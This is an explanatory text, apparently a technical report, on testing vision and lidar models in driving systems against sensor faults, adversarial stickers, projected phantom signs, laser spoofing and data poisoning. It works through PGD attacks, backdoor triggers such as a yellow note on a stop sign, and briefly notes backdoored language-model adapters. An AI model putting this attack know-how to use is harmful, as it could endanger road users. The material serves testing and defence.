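| Bit stuck at 0 | Part of the number | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exponent | Practically 0 |
| 10 | Exponent | 0.05 |
| 11 | Exponent | 0.20 |
| 12 | Exponent | 0.80 (the bit is already 0) |
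| 13 | Significand | 0.55 |
| 16 | Significand | 0.77 |

The significand holds the digits of the number, and each further bit changes the value half as much as the one before. The errors in the charge estimate followed the same pattern. Stuck high-order exponent bits caused large errors, and the influence of the significand bits fell steeply. Bits 3 to 10 had no effect when stuck at 1, because they were already 1 in all the readings.

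Of the 372 faults, 312 are in the significand. If a tester weighted all faults equally, the share of correct estimates would probably be reassuring, mostly because of faults too small to matter. Reporting results for exponent and significand faults separately, or weighting each fault by its likelihood, would be more informative.

Bit 12 stuck at 1 doubles any scaled reading between 0.5 and 1, and a range check would reject the doubled readings. The scaled temperature stayed close to 1 throughout the discharge, so the injected error stayed about the same size. Yet the estimates were least accurate below 32.9% charge. When the same fault affected the current, the largest errors came above roughly 72.6%. How much the model relies on each input apparently changes as the battery empties, so a test at only one charge level could miss the dangerous range.

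Skoglund and colleagues conclude that common faults such as stuck bits can make the estimates markedly inaccurate, so a monitor has to detect them. They also see the monitor as a good boundary between the two standards, separating conventional measures from measures for AI. They plan to test the remaining failure modes and whether training on data that contain faults makes the model more robust.

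The experiment supports the conclusion about sensitivity, but it doesn't show how safe the estimator is. Skoglund and colleagues set no limit for a tolerable error and ran no monitor alongside the model, so nobody can sort the 372 outcomes into correct estimates, flagged errors and silent errors. The recordings also cover only discharging, while the worst hazard comes from overcharging. Skoglund and colleagues argue that the results are still relevant, because the next charge starts from any estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge. That is plausible, but a recording of a charging cycle would show whether it is true.

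### Camera and lidar faults in a complete driving system

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues injected faults into Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo combines camera images with lidar data, so one sensor can compensate for damage to the other. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and tested each one ten times in each of 100 simulated traffic scenarios.

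They drove every scenario with and without the fault. A safety violation was a collision, an obstruction of another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. A violation counted only if the drive without the fault had none. A genetic algorithm chose each fault's parameters. It started with a few random versions, kept those that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, and varied these further.

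The table gives the average number of violations per set of 100 scenarios for three faults that can affect either sensor.

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted mounting | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Shifted mounting | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to how Apollo uses the data. Apollo takes the distance to obstacles directly from the lidar, so tilting the lidar shifts the measured position of every obstacle. The camera mainly helps identify objects, and the lidar can correct for small shifts in the camera. Among the camera faults, a broken lens caused the most violations (34.2) and mist on the lens the fewest (0.2). Cracks destroy the outlines of objects, which remain visible when mist softens the image.

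A shift in the camera's colours caused 9.4 violations, all of them at traffic lights. When the image had a reddish tint, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. The second sensor, lidar, couldn't correct these errors because it can't measure the colour of a light.

The algorithm searched for harmful versions of each fault, so these numbers are not failure rates. When Tian and colleagues replaced the search with random sampling, they found fewer violations in the same scenarios. The 95 violations for a tilted lidar therefore mean that a harmful tilt exists in almost every scenario, not that 95% of tilted lidars lead to a violation. A search works well for finding weaknesses, but estimating a silent-failure rate requires faults drawn according to how often they occur. Tian and colleagues also counted only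 violations, not fault reports from the car, so their results don't show whether Apollo detected the faults.

The loss of laser beams caused 60.8 violations and circuit noise 51.0, fewer than any other lidar faults. Having fewer measurements may simply do less harm than having displaced ones. Tian and colleagues suggest instead that the software can adapt to an ageing sensor because the sensor declines slowly. This explanation is less convincing, because each scenario was a single drive and no lidar aged over months.

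### The image-corruption benchmark

Damaging images in fixed steps became common with Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition, and applied 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog, brightness and compression, at five strengths each. They asked researchers not to train on these types, because the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, should measure how well a model handles types of damage it was not trained on.

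Some types of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = Σ E_s,c / Σ E_s,c(AlexNet)

E_s,c is the model's error rate for damage type c at strength s, and both sums run over the five strengths. A value below 100% means the model makes fewer errors than AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 damage types. A second measure first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, so it captures only the deterioration caused by the damage.

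The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% on clean images to an average of 80% on foggy ones, and a newer model's rises from 24% to 60%. The newer model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, a clear improvement. But both error rates rose by 36 percentage points, so the relative measure is 100% and the newer model is no more robust against fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 cut AlexNet's clean error from 43.5% to 23.9% and reached a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but the relative measure hardly changed. A developer who replaces a model with a more accurate one therefore has to check the deterioration separately.

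They also built sequences of more than 30 images in which the damage changes only slightly from one image to the next, and counted how often the model's prediction changes. This test needs no labels, since the object stays the same. In a car, the test would reveal a model that alternates between two speed limits while the sign stays in view.

Safety engineers can reuse the damage types and strengths from this benchmark, but its score was designed to compare classifiers on everyday photographs. The score gives all 15 types equal weight and doesn't test any safety mechanism. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance across types of damage, weighted by how often each occurs in practice. Equal weights are at best a rough approximation of this, because real frequencies vary with where a system is used. For example, cars encounter snow more often in Norway than in Spain.

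### Synthetic and real damage

Software can quickly darken a photograph to test a car's vision model, but the model has to work in real darkness. Evidence is mixed on whether performance on artificially damaged images predicts performance in real conditions, and it varies with the type of damage.

Of the kinds of synthetic damage, blur has the best record of predicting how models handle real damage. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), a model's robustness to synthetic blur is a very good predictor of its robustness to real blur. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares many models on synthetic damage and on natural differences between image collections. Robustness to changes in brightness, blur and colour saturation tracked robustness to the natural differences better than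 robustness to other kinds of damage did. However, these natural differences can be new photographs or frames from videos, which are quite different from rain on a car's camera.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions* also cites experiments in which robustness to the usual set of synthetic corruptions did not correlate with robustness to natural ones. Its own results help reconcile the conflicting findings, because some selections of corruptions predicted natural robustness much better than others, and averaging over a standard set can hide a good predictor among several poor ones.

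Synthetic damage may also be too harsh. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who argue that benchmarks like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, though not in all. Tian and colleagues compared their own fault models with similar corruptions from an existing benchmark, running Apollo in the same scenarios with the same search. The benchmark's brighter images led to 9.6 violations, against 28.1 for their own model of overexposure. For misaligned sensors, the figures were 52.5 and 95.9. Two injectors for nominally the same fault can thus produce violation counts that differ by a factor of about two or three. The counts alone can't show which fault model is more realistic.

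To check their fault models, Tian and colleagues repeated some of the simulated failures with a real car. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, tilted or shifted the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. In five rounds of ten cases per fault, the car reproduced on average 60% of the failures with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80% with the shifted lidar, 82% with the tilted lidar and 92% with the strong light.

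This is the most direct evidence, and it supports testing with synthetic damage, at least for large faults. But every case tested on the car had already failed in the simulation, so the experiment shows how many simulated failures are real but can't reveal real failures that the simulation missed. Mist and dust on the lens caused hardly any violations in the simulation, and the researchers didn't try them on the car, so the evidence that Apollo tolerates mist comes only from simulated mist. Paper and confetti are also substitutes for real dirt, though they resemble it more closely than altered pixels do.

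Nobody has made even this comparison for most faults. Possenti and colleagues state that they have not calibrated their four fault strengths against measurements from damaged sensors, and they advise reading the results as "sensitivity evidence" rather than safety figures. A tester can use such results to rank faults and to find the strength at which a model begins to fail, but the toolkit's "severe" setting may be milder or worse than the damage that occurs on the road.

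A developer who needs an error rate therefore has to calibrate the injector for the specific sensor. For the muddy lens, the developer could mount a clean camera and a muddy one side by side, drive past the signs, and then add mud to the clean images until it matches the real mud in size, position and opacity. If the model misses 20% of the signs through real mud but only 5% through injected mud, the fault model lacks something that affects recognition, such as the blur around the edge of each splash.

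## Deliberately manipulated inputs

An attacker can try thousands of changes to an image and keep the one that does the most harm, whereas mud lands on a lens at random. The silent-failure rate from a thousand runs with a muddy lens averages over random changes, so it poorly predicts how a model performs under attack. In *Towards Secure AI Systems* (2023), von Twickel reported that one traffic-sign classifier classified 79% of signs correctly in heavy rain but only 21% under a standard attack.

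### Searching for the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the parameters θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes the input x:

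maximise L(θ, x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input value i

Here d is the change and e is the budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the attacker may make each pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker, which people hardly notice. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input value on the loss. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats:

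xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

A classifier with just two inputs shows one step in numbers. Suppose it rates a sign by its redness x₁ and its roundness x₂, both between 0 and 1, and reports a stop sign if the score is positive:

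score = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

A real stop sign has the values (0.6, 0.5) and a score of 0.3, so the classifier recognises it. With the common loss ln(1 + exp(−score)), the loss is 0.55 and its gradient is (−1.28, 0.85), so the loss rises if redness falls and roundness increases. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the first step leads to (0.55, 0.55). The score drops to 0.05 and the loss rises to 0.67, but the classifier still recognises the sign. The second step leads to (0.50, 0.60) and lowers the score to −0.2, so the classifier misses the sign. A third step would exceed the budget, so the projection would undo it.

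Random damage of the same size is much less harmful. If both inputs shift by 0.1 in random directions, the four possible scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Only one is a miss, and the average is still 0.3. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. If n inputs have the same weight, chosen changes move the score in proportion to n, while random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it in proportion to √n. For 10,000 pixel values, chosen changes therefore move the score about a hundred times as far as random ones typically do.

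### Pixels, stickers and laser beams

PGD as described needs the model's gradient and control over every pixel. An attacker at the roadside usually has neither, but can influence what the sensors record in other ways.

| Manipulation | Access the attacker needs | Test bench |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | The image data between camera and model | The model on a computer, with recorded images |
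| Sticker or printed pattern | The sign, or another surface in the camera's view | Printed samples in front of a real camera, then a drive past them |
| Projected or displayed sign | A projector, or control of a digital billboard | A projector or screen in front of the complete car |
| False lidar returns | A clear view of the lidar, and a laser or mirror | A real lidar on a closed road, or a simulation |

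An attacker can only change pixels in a moving car by breaking into its data path, which is a matter of IT security. Testers still use digital changes because they can try thousands of them with little effort and find weak points before printing anything.

A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, and in different light. Researchers therefore search for a pattern that maximises the average loss over many simulated views rather than the loss on one image. The simulated views are approximations, so they also print the result and photograph it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, describes stickers that fit the edges of traffic signs. Its tests covered four recognition networks and printed samples at different distances and viewing angles.

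An attacker can display or project a fake sign without such a search. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla Model X on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Tesla also braked for a pedestrian they projected onto the road, and the Mobileye 630 driver-assistance device reported a projected road sign as real. According to the paper, the equipment costs a few hundred dollars and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

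Accounts differ on how long the sign has to appear. Nassi and colleagues give 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, while *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news summary from Vumetric, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye. A camera that takes 20 images per second would capture two or three images in 125 milliseconds and eight in 0.42 seconds. A tester should therefore vary the duration instead of adopting either figure.

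The cars in these experiments are several generations old, but the problem remains relevant because the camera records a projected sign accurately. BSI concludes that AI systems need contextual information to deal with such signs. Nassi and colleagues built a check from four small networks that examine an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it reached a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives.

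Attackers can use lasers to add false points to lidar data or hide real ones, but even a mirror can be enough. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, which made objects appear or disappear and disrupted the open-source driving software Autoware. The study also provides a test framework in the driving simulator CARLA, so testers can repeat the attack without putting anyone at risk.

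### The attacker as part of the fault model

For the muddy lens, the fault model specified the size, place and duration of the patch. For an attack, it also has to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. Two invented entries might look like this:

| | Sticker on a stop sign | Laser aimed at the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car passes without registering the sign | The car fails to detect a pedestrian |
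| Knowledge | Public recognition models, but not the car's own | The lidar's type and scan timing |
| Access | The sign, for five minutes | A place beside a straight road |
| Budget | 20% of the sign's surface | A beam that covers 20° of the lidar's view |
| Duration | The whole approach | From 100 metres away until the car passes |
| Acceptance criterion | The car registers the sign in all 30 approaches | The car detects the pedestrian or reports a lidar fault in time to stop |

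The choice of attack method depends most on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate its gradient. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and often uses a transfer attack, which means developing the manipulated input on a publicly available model and hoping that it also works on the unknown one. Developers can test white-box attacks on their own models even if no outsider could carry them out, but they should report white-box and black-box results separately.

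Some attack goals are also harder to achieve than others. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes attempts to make models misread German and American traffic signs in specific ways. Getting a model to read a stop sign as a speed limit was the hardest, probably because the two signs look so different. A test result for one such misreading therefore doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause another.

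Describing the budget of a lidar attack takes more than a single number such as e. *Navigating Threats* (2024) lists the number of false points, the attacker's control over their distance, pattern and three-dimensional shape, and whether the attack works on a moving vehicle. Testers can use each as a parameter of the fault model.

The fault model should also state the conditions under which a false sensor reading becomes dangerous. According to *SoK* (2025), a laser that hides an object causes a collision only if the lidar dominates the combined sensor data and the effect persists at close range. If a car gives its camera and lidar equal weight, the tester has to attack the camera as well or show that the camera prevents the collision.

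### Stickers against commercial cars

Researchers disagree about whether such attacks matter outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier studies they reviewed each tested at most one vehicle model. They tested four recent models from the best-selling brands in the United States for their own study, which was presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

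The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a car's camera. They developed each pattern on two public models and printed it for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

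The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason is the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability f in each of m stretches of road, the probabilities for the whole approach are

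hidden sign: fᵐ

fake sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and five stretches, the hidden sign succeeds in 3% of approaches and the fake sign in 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the formulas to white-box tests of the three attacks, and the success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. These formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same sticker in the same light will tend to work in all of them or in none. The true success rate is therefore probably higher than calculated for hidden signs and lower for fake signs.

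Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, however, because the one car without it resisted every sticker. The car that two of the stickers fooled did have a memory. Wang and colleagues could not look inside the commercial systems, so the other reasons remain unknown.

The low speed also favoured the cars. The number of stretches is

m = D / (v · t)

where D is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise the sign. With D = 30 metres and t = 1 second, there are about 13 stretches at 5 mph but only 2.2 at 30 mph. A sticker that works in 90% of stretches would hide the sign in 24% of the slow approaches and 79% of the faster ones. In addition, three failures in a row are weak evidence for any single combination. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The study thus shows that published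 success rates don't carry over to commercial cars, but 6.67% is no estimate of the risk in normal traffic.

### Attacks adapted to the defences

Because a car's memory makes attacks with fake signs easier, an attacker can switch to those. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create such signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The patterns resemble advertising or graffiti, so they could go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took them for real signs.

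They tested the patterns on two commercial cars, driving past ten times per set-up and clearing the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which tested only hiding signs on the road and predicted that faking them would be easier. However, the tests measured only what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. Ma and colleagues examined braking only in simulation, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Older patterns never made it stop because the model recognised them too late.

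Defences against such patterns can also stop the model from recognising genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tried three programs that search the image for suspicious areas. The most effective reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the model still recognised 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of the attacks succeeded. Testers therefore have to repeat the golden run with the defence switched on.

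Lidar manufacturers have also added protection. Some newer devices send pairs of pulses with a varying gap and ignore reflections whose gap doesn't match, mainly to prevent interference between lidars. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested two such lidars in the laboratory. An older laser attack removed at most about 20% of the points. They then used the lidar's scan timing to fire the laser only when the lidar was scanning the target, which gave the laser time to cool and let it pulse much faster. This version removed 100% of the points from one lidar and 96% from the other.

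Sato and colleagues also attacked a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting when it was about 110 metres away. With a lidar that doesn't use matched pulses, their laser hid a pedestrian at the roadside in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance, excluding reaction time. Without the laser, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres.

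At 60 km/h, the adapted attack on a protected lidar succeeded in 50% of cases between 20 and 30 metres. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at this distance, so the laser may not have caused the misses there. At 50 to 70 metres, where the detector worked perfectly without an attack, the attack always succeeded.

In a separate test, the driving software controlled the vehicle. It stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when the laser was off, but drove into it when the laser was on. The collision occurred at only 5 km/h and with an object detector that relied on lidar alone. No experiment in the study combined high speed with automatic driving. Sato and colleagues also point out that the laser leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data, which a monitor should be able to detect. The car could then at least slow down.

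Attackers can also make a car miscalculate its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes laser attacks that shifted the calculated position in three localisation programs by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. Such attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where the lidar detects many distinct features that help determine the position. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues overcame this by varying the false points over time. They also developed a defence that detected the attack using the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure movement without light.

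Sceptics can still argue that the human driver and the car's other safety systems can prevent harm, a point that *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023), a study of attacks on adaptive cruise control, emphasises. The first version of the phantom study by Nassi and colleagues noted that nobody had yet encountered the earlier kinds of attack outside research, because attackers would risk exposing their identity. Someone who only wants to cause a crash could also throw a rock. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of a driverless service, and that attacking its technology suits this aim better.

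The sceptics' case is strongest for hidden signs in a car with an attentive driver, and weaker for fake signs and for driverless vehicles that depend heavily on lidar. A developer cannot take a success rate from the literature in either case, because it depends on the car's memory, its sensors and the attacker's goal. The developer has to test the attack on the actual system, with an attacker who knows its defences.

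### Failed attacks and formal proofs

A failed attack shows only that the method used found no weakness in the model. Ma and colleagues compared several methods on the same eight recognition models. An older pattern had a success rate of 98.6% on the model it was optimised for, but averaged only 17% across all eight. The new patterns averaged 82.7%. A tester who had used only the older pattern would have considered most of these models robust.

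PGD can also fail for technical reasons. Suppose the two-input classifier first rounds its inputs to one decimal place. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can still find the harmful input (0.5, 0.6) by trying a few values.

Testers can make PGD more thorough by restarting it from many random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks won't find much more harmful changes. But they acknowledge that isolated worse cases may exist, and that nobody can be certain an attack has found the most harmful change.

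Formal verification addresses this gap by trying to prove that no harmful change exists within the budget. For the two-input classifier, this takes one line. The lowest possible score is

lowest score = score − e · (3 + 2)

With e = 0.05, the lowest score is 0.05, so no permitted change can hide the sign. With e = 0.1, it is −0.2, so the sign is vulnerable. A neural network has too many interacting parts for such a simple formula, so verification programs instead calculate bounds on its outputs, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, the program can divide the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being active or inactive, and calculate tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can grow so quickly that the program runs out of time.

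In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers compare these programs. A typical task consists of a network, an image, a budget and a time limit. The program can prove that the classification stays correct, present a counterexample, or give no answer. It earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof would be worse than none. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

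Testers can combine the two methods. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. PGD finds a harmful change for 30 of them, a verification program proves that 50 are safe, and 20 remain undecided. So between 50% and 70% of the images are robust within this budget. A tester who relied on PGD alone would report 70%, the top of that range.

Such a proof covers only the chosen images and the changes that the tester has described mathematically. It works well for small changes in brightness but less well for a sticker of unknown shape. It does not help against a projected stop sign, because the model is working as intended when it recognises the sign. Rounding causes a further difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks calculate with a limited number of digits. In borderline cases, two programs running the same network on the same input can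 therefore produce different results, one that violates the requirement and one that does not. For this reason, the competition's organisers check every counterexample in one fixed software environment. As with the battery model, the developer also has to repeat the borderline cases on the car's own control unit.

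## Poisoned training data

A tester can add mud to a recorded image and take it away again while the model stays the same. Wrong training data have already influenced the model's parameters, so here the tester has to run the training procedure T on two versions of the training set:

θ_clean = T(D, a, s)

θ_faulty = T(D′, a, s)

D is the original training set and D′ is the altered one. The design choices a and the random starting values s stay the same. The model trained on D, with parameters θ_clean, provides the golden run. The tester compares it with the model trained on D′, using the same test images for both.

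A "clean" dataset may still contain faults, because "clean" only means that the tester added none. *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 33% of the images in a popular open dataset for self-driving cars had wrong or missing labels. If such a dataset is used as D, the test measures only the effect of additional faults.

### Four kinds of fault

Training data can be wrong by accident or through data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data to make the resulting model misbehave. The attacker might work for a labelling company or upload pictures to a website where developers collect images. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also mentions attackers who intercept the data during collection.

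| Fault | Change to the training set | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault | Wrong labels, duplicates or missing images | More errors, mostly unpredictable |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Wrong labels where they do the most harm | More errors overall |
| Poisoning aimed at one input | Slightly altered images with plausible labels | A wrong output for one chosen image |
| Backdoor | Images with a trigger, often with a wrong label | A wrong output whenever the trigger appears |

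*Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan et al., 2021) defines three faults, in which randomly chosen training images are mislabelled, duplicated or removed. A 10% fault in a set of 40,000 images affects 4,000 of them. More duplicates don't always do more harm, because duplicating 10% of the images gives those images extra weight, while duplicating 99% is almost the same as training on the whole set twice.

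Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is the easiest attack to notice, since an ordinary test with correct labels can reveal the loss. An attack on a single input is much less conspicuous. One method, feature collision, starts with a harmless image x_b from the class that the attacker wants the model to report. The attacker then looks for an altered version x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

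where x_t is the target image, f(x) the network's internal description of an image, and β the weight on keeping the change small. To a person, x still looks like x_b, but to the network it resembles the target. Training on x with its apparently correct label can therefore pull the target into the wrong class, and nobody has to alter the target itself.

Feature collision depends heavily on the exact target image. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020) reports that the attack succeeded only 7% of the time when the target image was mirrored. A car's camera captures a sign from constantly changing distances and angles, so backdoors are the more serious concern for driving.

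### A yellow note on a traffic sign

BSI illustrates a backdoor with yellow sticky notes on traffic signs. The attacker adds images of signs with such notes to the training set and gives them a wrong label, for example "100 km/h". The model learns to associate the note with that label, so the attacker can later make it misread a real stop sign by sticking a note on it. The attacker creates this weakness during training, whereas a sticker attack that targets only the finished model has to exploit a weakness the model already has.

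A classifier with two inputs shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose it distinguishes stop signs from speed limits by the score

score = 4s + v·n − 2

where s is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for a speed limit, n is 1 if there is a yellow note, and a positive score means "stop sign". Without a note, a stop sign scores 2 and a speed limit −2, whatever the value of v. The poisoned images push v down during training, say to −5. A stop sign with a note then scores −3, and the classifier reports a speed limit. A test set without notes can't reveal this, however large it is.

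Real networks have no separate parameter for a backdoor's trigger, such as a yellow note, so a backdoor may slightly affect other outputs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in models for small images of digits and clothing succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar result for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train to customize a language model. A standard test report showed no meaningful difference between a clean adapter and one with a fully effective backdoor.

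Alagarswamy and colleagues require training, test and evaluation data to be independent of each other. This helps to expose a model that has merely memorised its training images, but testing on independent images without yellow notes still does not reveal the backdoor. If the attacker poisons the collection before the developer splits it into these sets, the model even scores higher when it gives the attacker's answer. Likewise, if labellers make the same mistake throughout the collection, the model scores higher when it repeats that mistake.

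### The retraining test

A retraining test for the yellow note could run as follows:

1. The tester chooses the type and amount of poisoning. For 1% of a 40,000-image set, the tester adds a note to 400 randomly chosen signs and labels them "100 km/h".
2. The altered set goes through the developer's usual data screening. The tester keeps a list of the 400 images to check what the screening finds.
3. The tester trains five models on the poisoned set without screening, five on the set that remains after screening, and five on the clean set, each time with different random seeds.
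4. All 15 models classify the same test images, once without notes and once with them.
5. The tester compares the results with acceptance criteria set before the test.

Three figures describe the outcome:

clean accuracy = correct outputs on clean images / all clean images

attack success rate = triggered images with the attacker's output / all triggered images

screening rate = poisoned samples found / poisoned samples injected

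The attack success rate should exclude signs that actually show 100 km/h, because that output would be correct. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also counts only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, and reports the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. The clean models must also classify the images with notes, since a note may simply cover an important part of the sign.

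Suppose clean accuracy is 97.1% for the clean models and 96.9% for the unscreened poisoned ones, while the note leads to "100 km/h" in 0.4% and 93% of cases, respectively. The random seeds could easily explain the difference in clean accuracy, but not the difference in attack success. If the screening finds 360 of the 400 poisoned images, its detection rate is 90%. Testing the models trained after screening shows whether the remaining 40 are enough for a backdoor. The tester also has to count the harmless images that the screening rejects, because these may include rare but important signs.

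Some screening methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *RPP* (2026) describes one that is certain to detect a poisoned sample if the trigger exceeds a size that varies by sample. With smaller triggers, attacks in its experiments had difficulty reaching high success rates. The paper considers defences unnecessary when fewer than 50% of attacks succeed, but this threshold is unsuitable for a car, because a note that keeps the model from recognising a stop sign in 40% of approaches is still dangerous.

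### Experiments with random faults

Karthik Pattabiraman's group at the University of British Columbia injects random faults into training data to test how well models tolerate them. In an example Pattabiraman presented in a talk, wrong labels on 30% of the training data reduced a model's accuracy from 87% to 74%. The group's 2021 study used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with 39,209 training images of 43 signs, and two other image collections. One network trained with 30% wrong labels mistook a 70 km/h sign for a right-hand bend sign.

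The researchers measure the damage by the accuracy delta:

accuracy delta = images that only the clean model gets right / all images that the clean model gets right

Suppose the clean model classifies 870 of 1,000 images correctly and the faulty one 740. If the faulty model misses 150 of the 870 but gets 20 right that the clean model got wrong, accuracy falls by 13 percentage points and the accuracy delta is 150/870, or 17.2%.

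They also combined seven different networks by majority vote. The table gives the accuracy on traffic signs when the fault affects 30% of the training data.

| Fault | Best single network | Vote of seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Duplicates | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Missing images | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| Wrong labels | 89.0% | 91.6% |

Missing images reduced the vote's accuracy more than wrong labels did, but the accuracy delta was higher for wrong labels (0.60%) than for missing images (0.19%). For the vote, Chan and colleagues calculate the delta only from images that all seven clean networks classified correctly, so it probably leaves out many difficult images. A tester who reports only one of these measures could direct the developer to the wrong problem.

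The group's 2022 study found a much larger effect in chest X-rays. With 10% wrong labels, the accuracy of a network that detects pneumonia fell from 90% to 55%. Chan and colleagues compared five countermeasures. Label smoothing and a vote of five networks worked best in this example, each limiting the accuracy delta to 5%. Label smoothing replaces a label such as (0, 1, 0) with softer values such as (0.033, 0.933, 0.033). Label correction, which uses a second network to repair wrong labels, left the accuracy delta at 29%.

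These results don't apply to deliberate attacks, which the study excludes. According to the study, defences against poisoning often look for patterns that random errors lack. Conversely, a vote among networks offers little protection if they all learn the same backdoor from the same poisoned images. The developer therefore has to test for both random errors and deliberate poisoning.

### Poisoning attacks under equal conditions

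Published success rates for poisoning attacks are hard to compare because researchers used different networks, datasets and training methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tested six attacks under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In some tests they trained the whole network from scratch, and in others only the last layer of a network already trained on clean images. They also recreated the original test conditions for four of the attacks.

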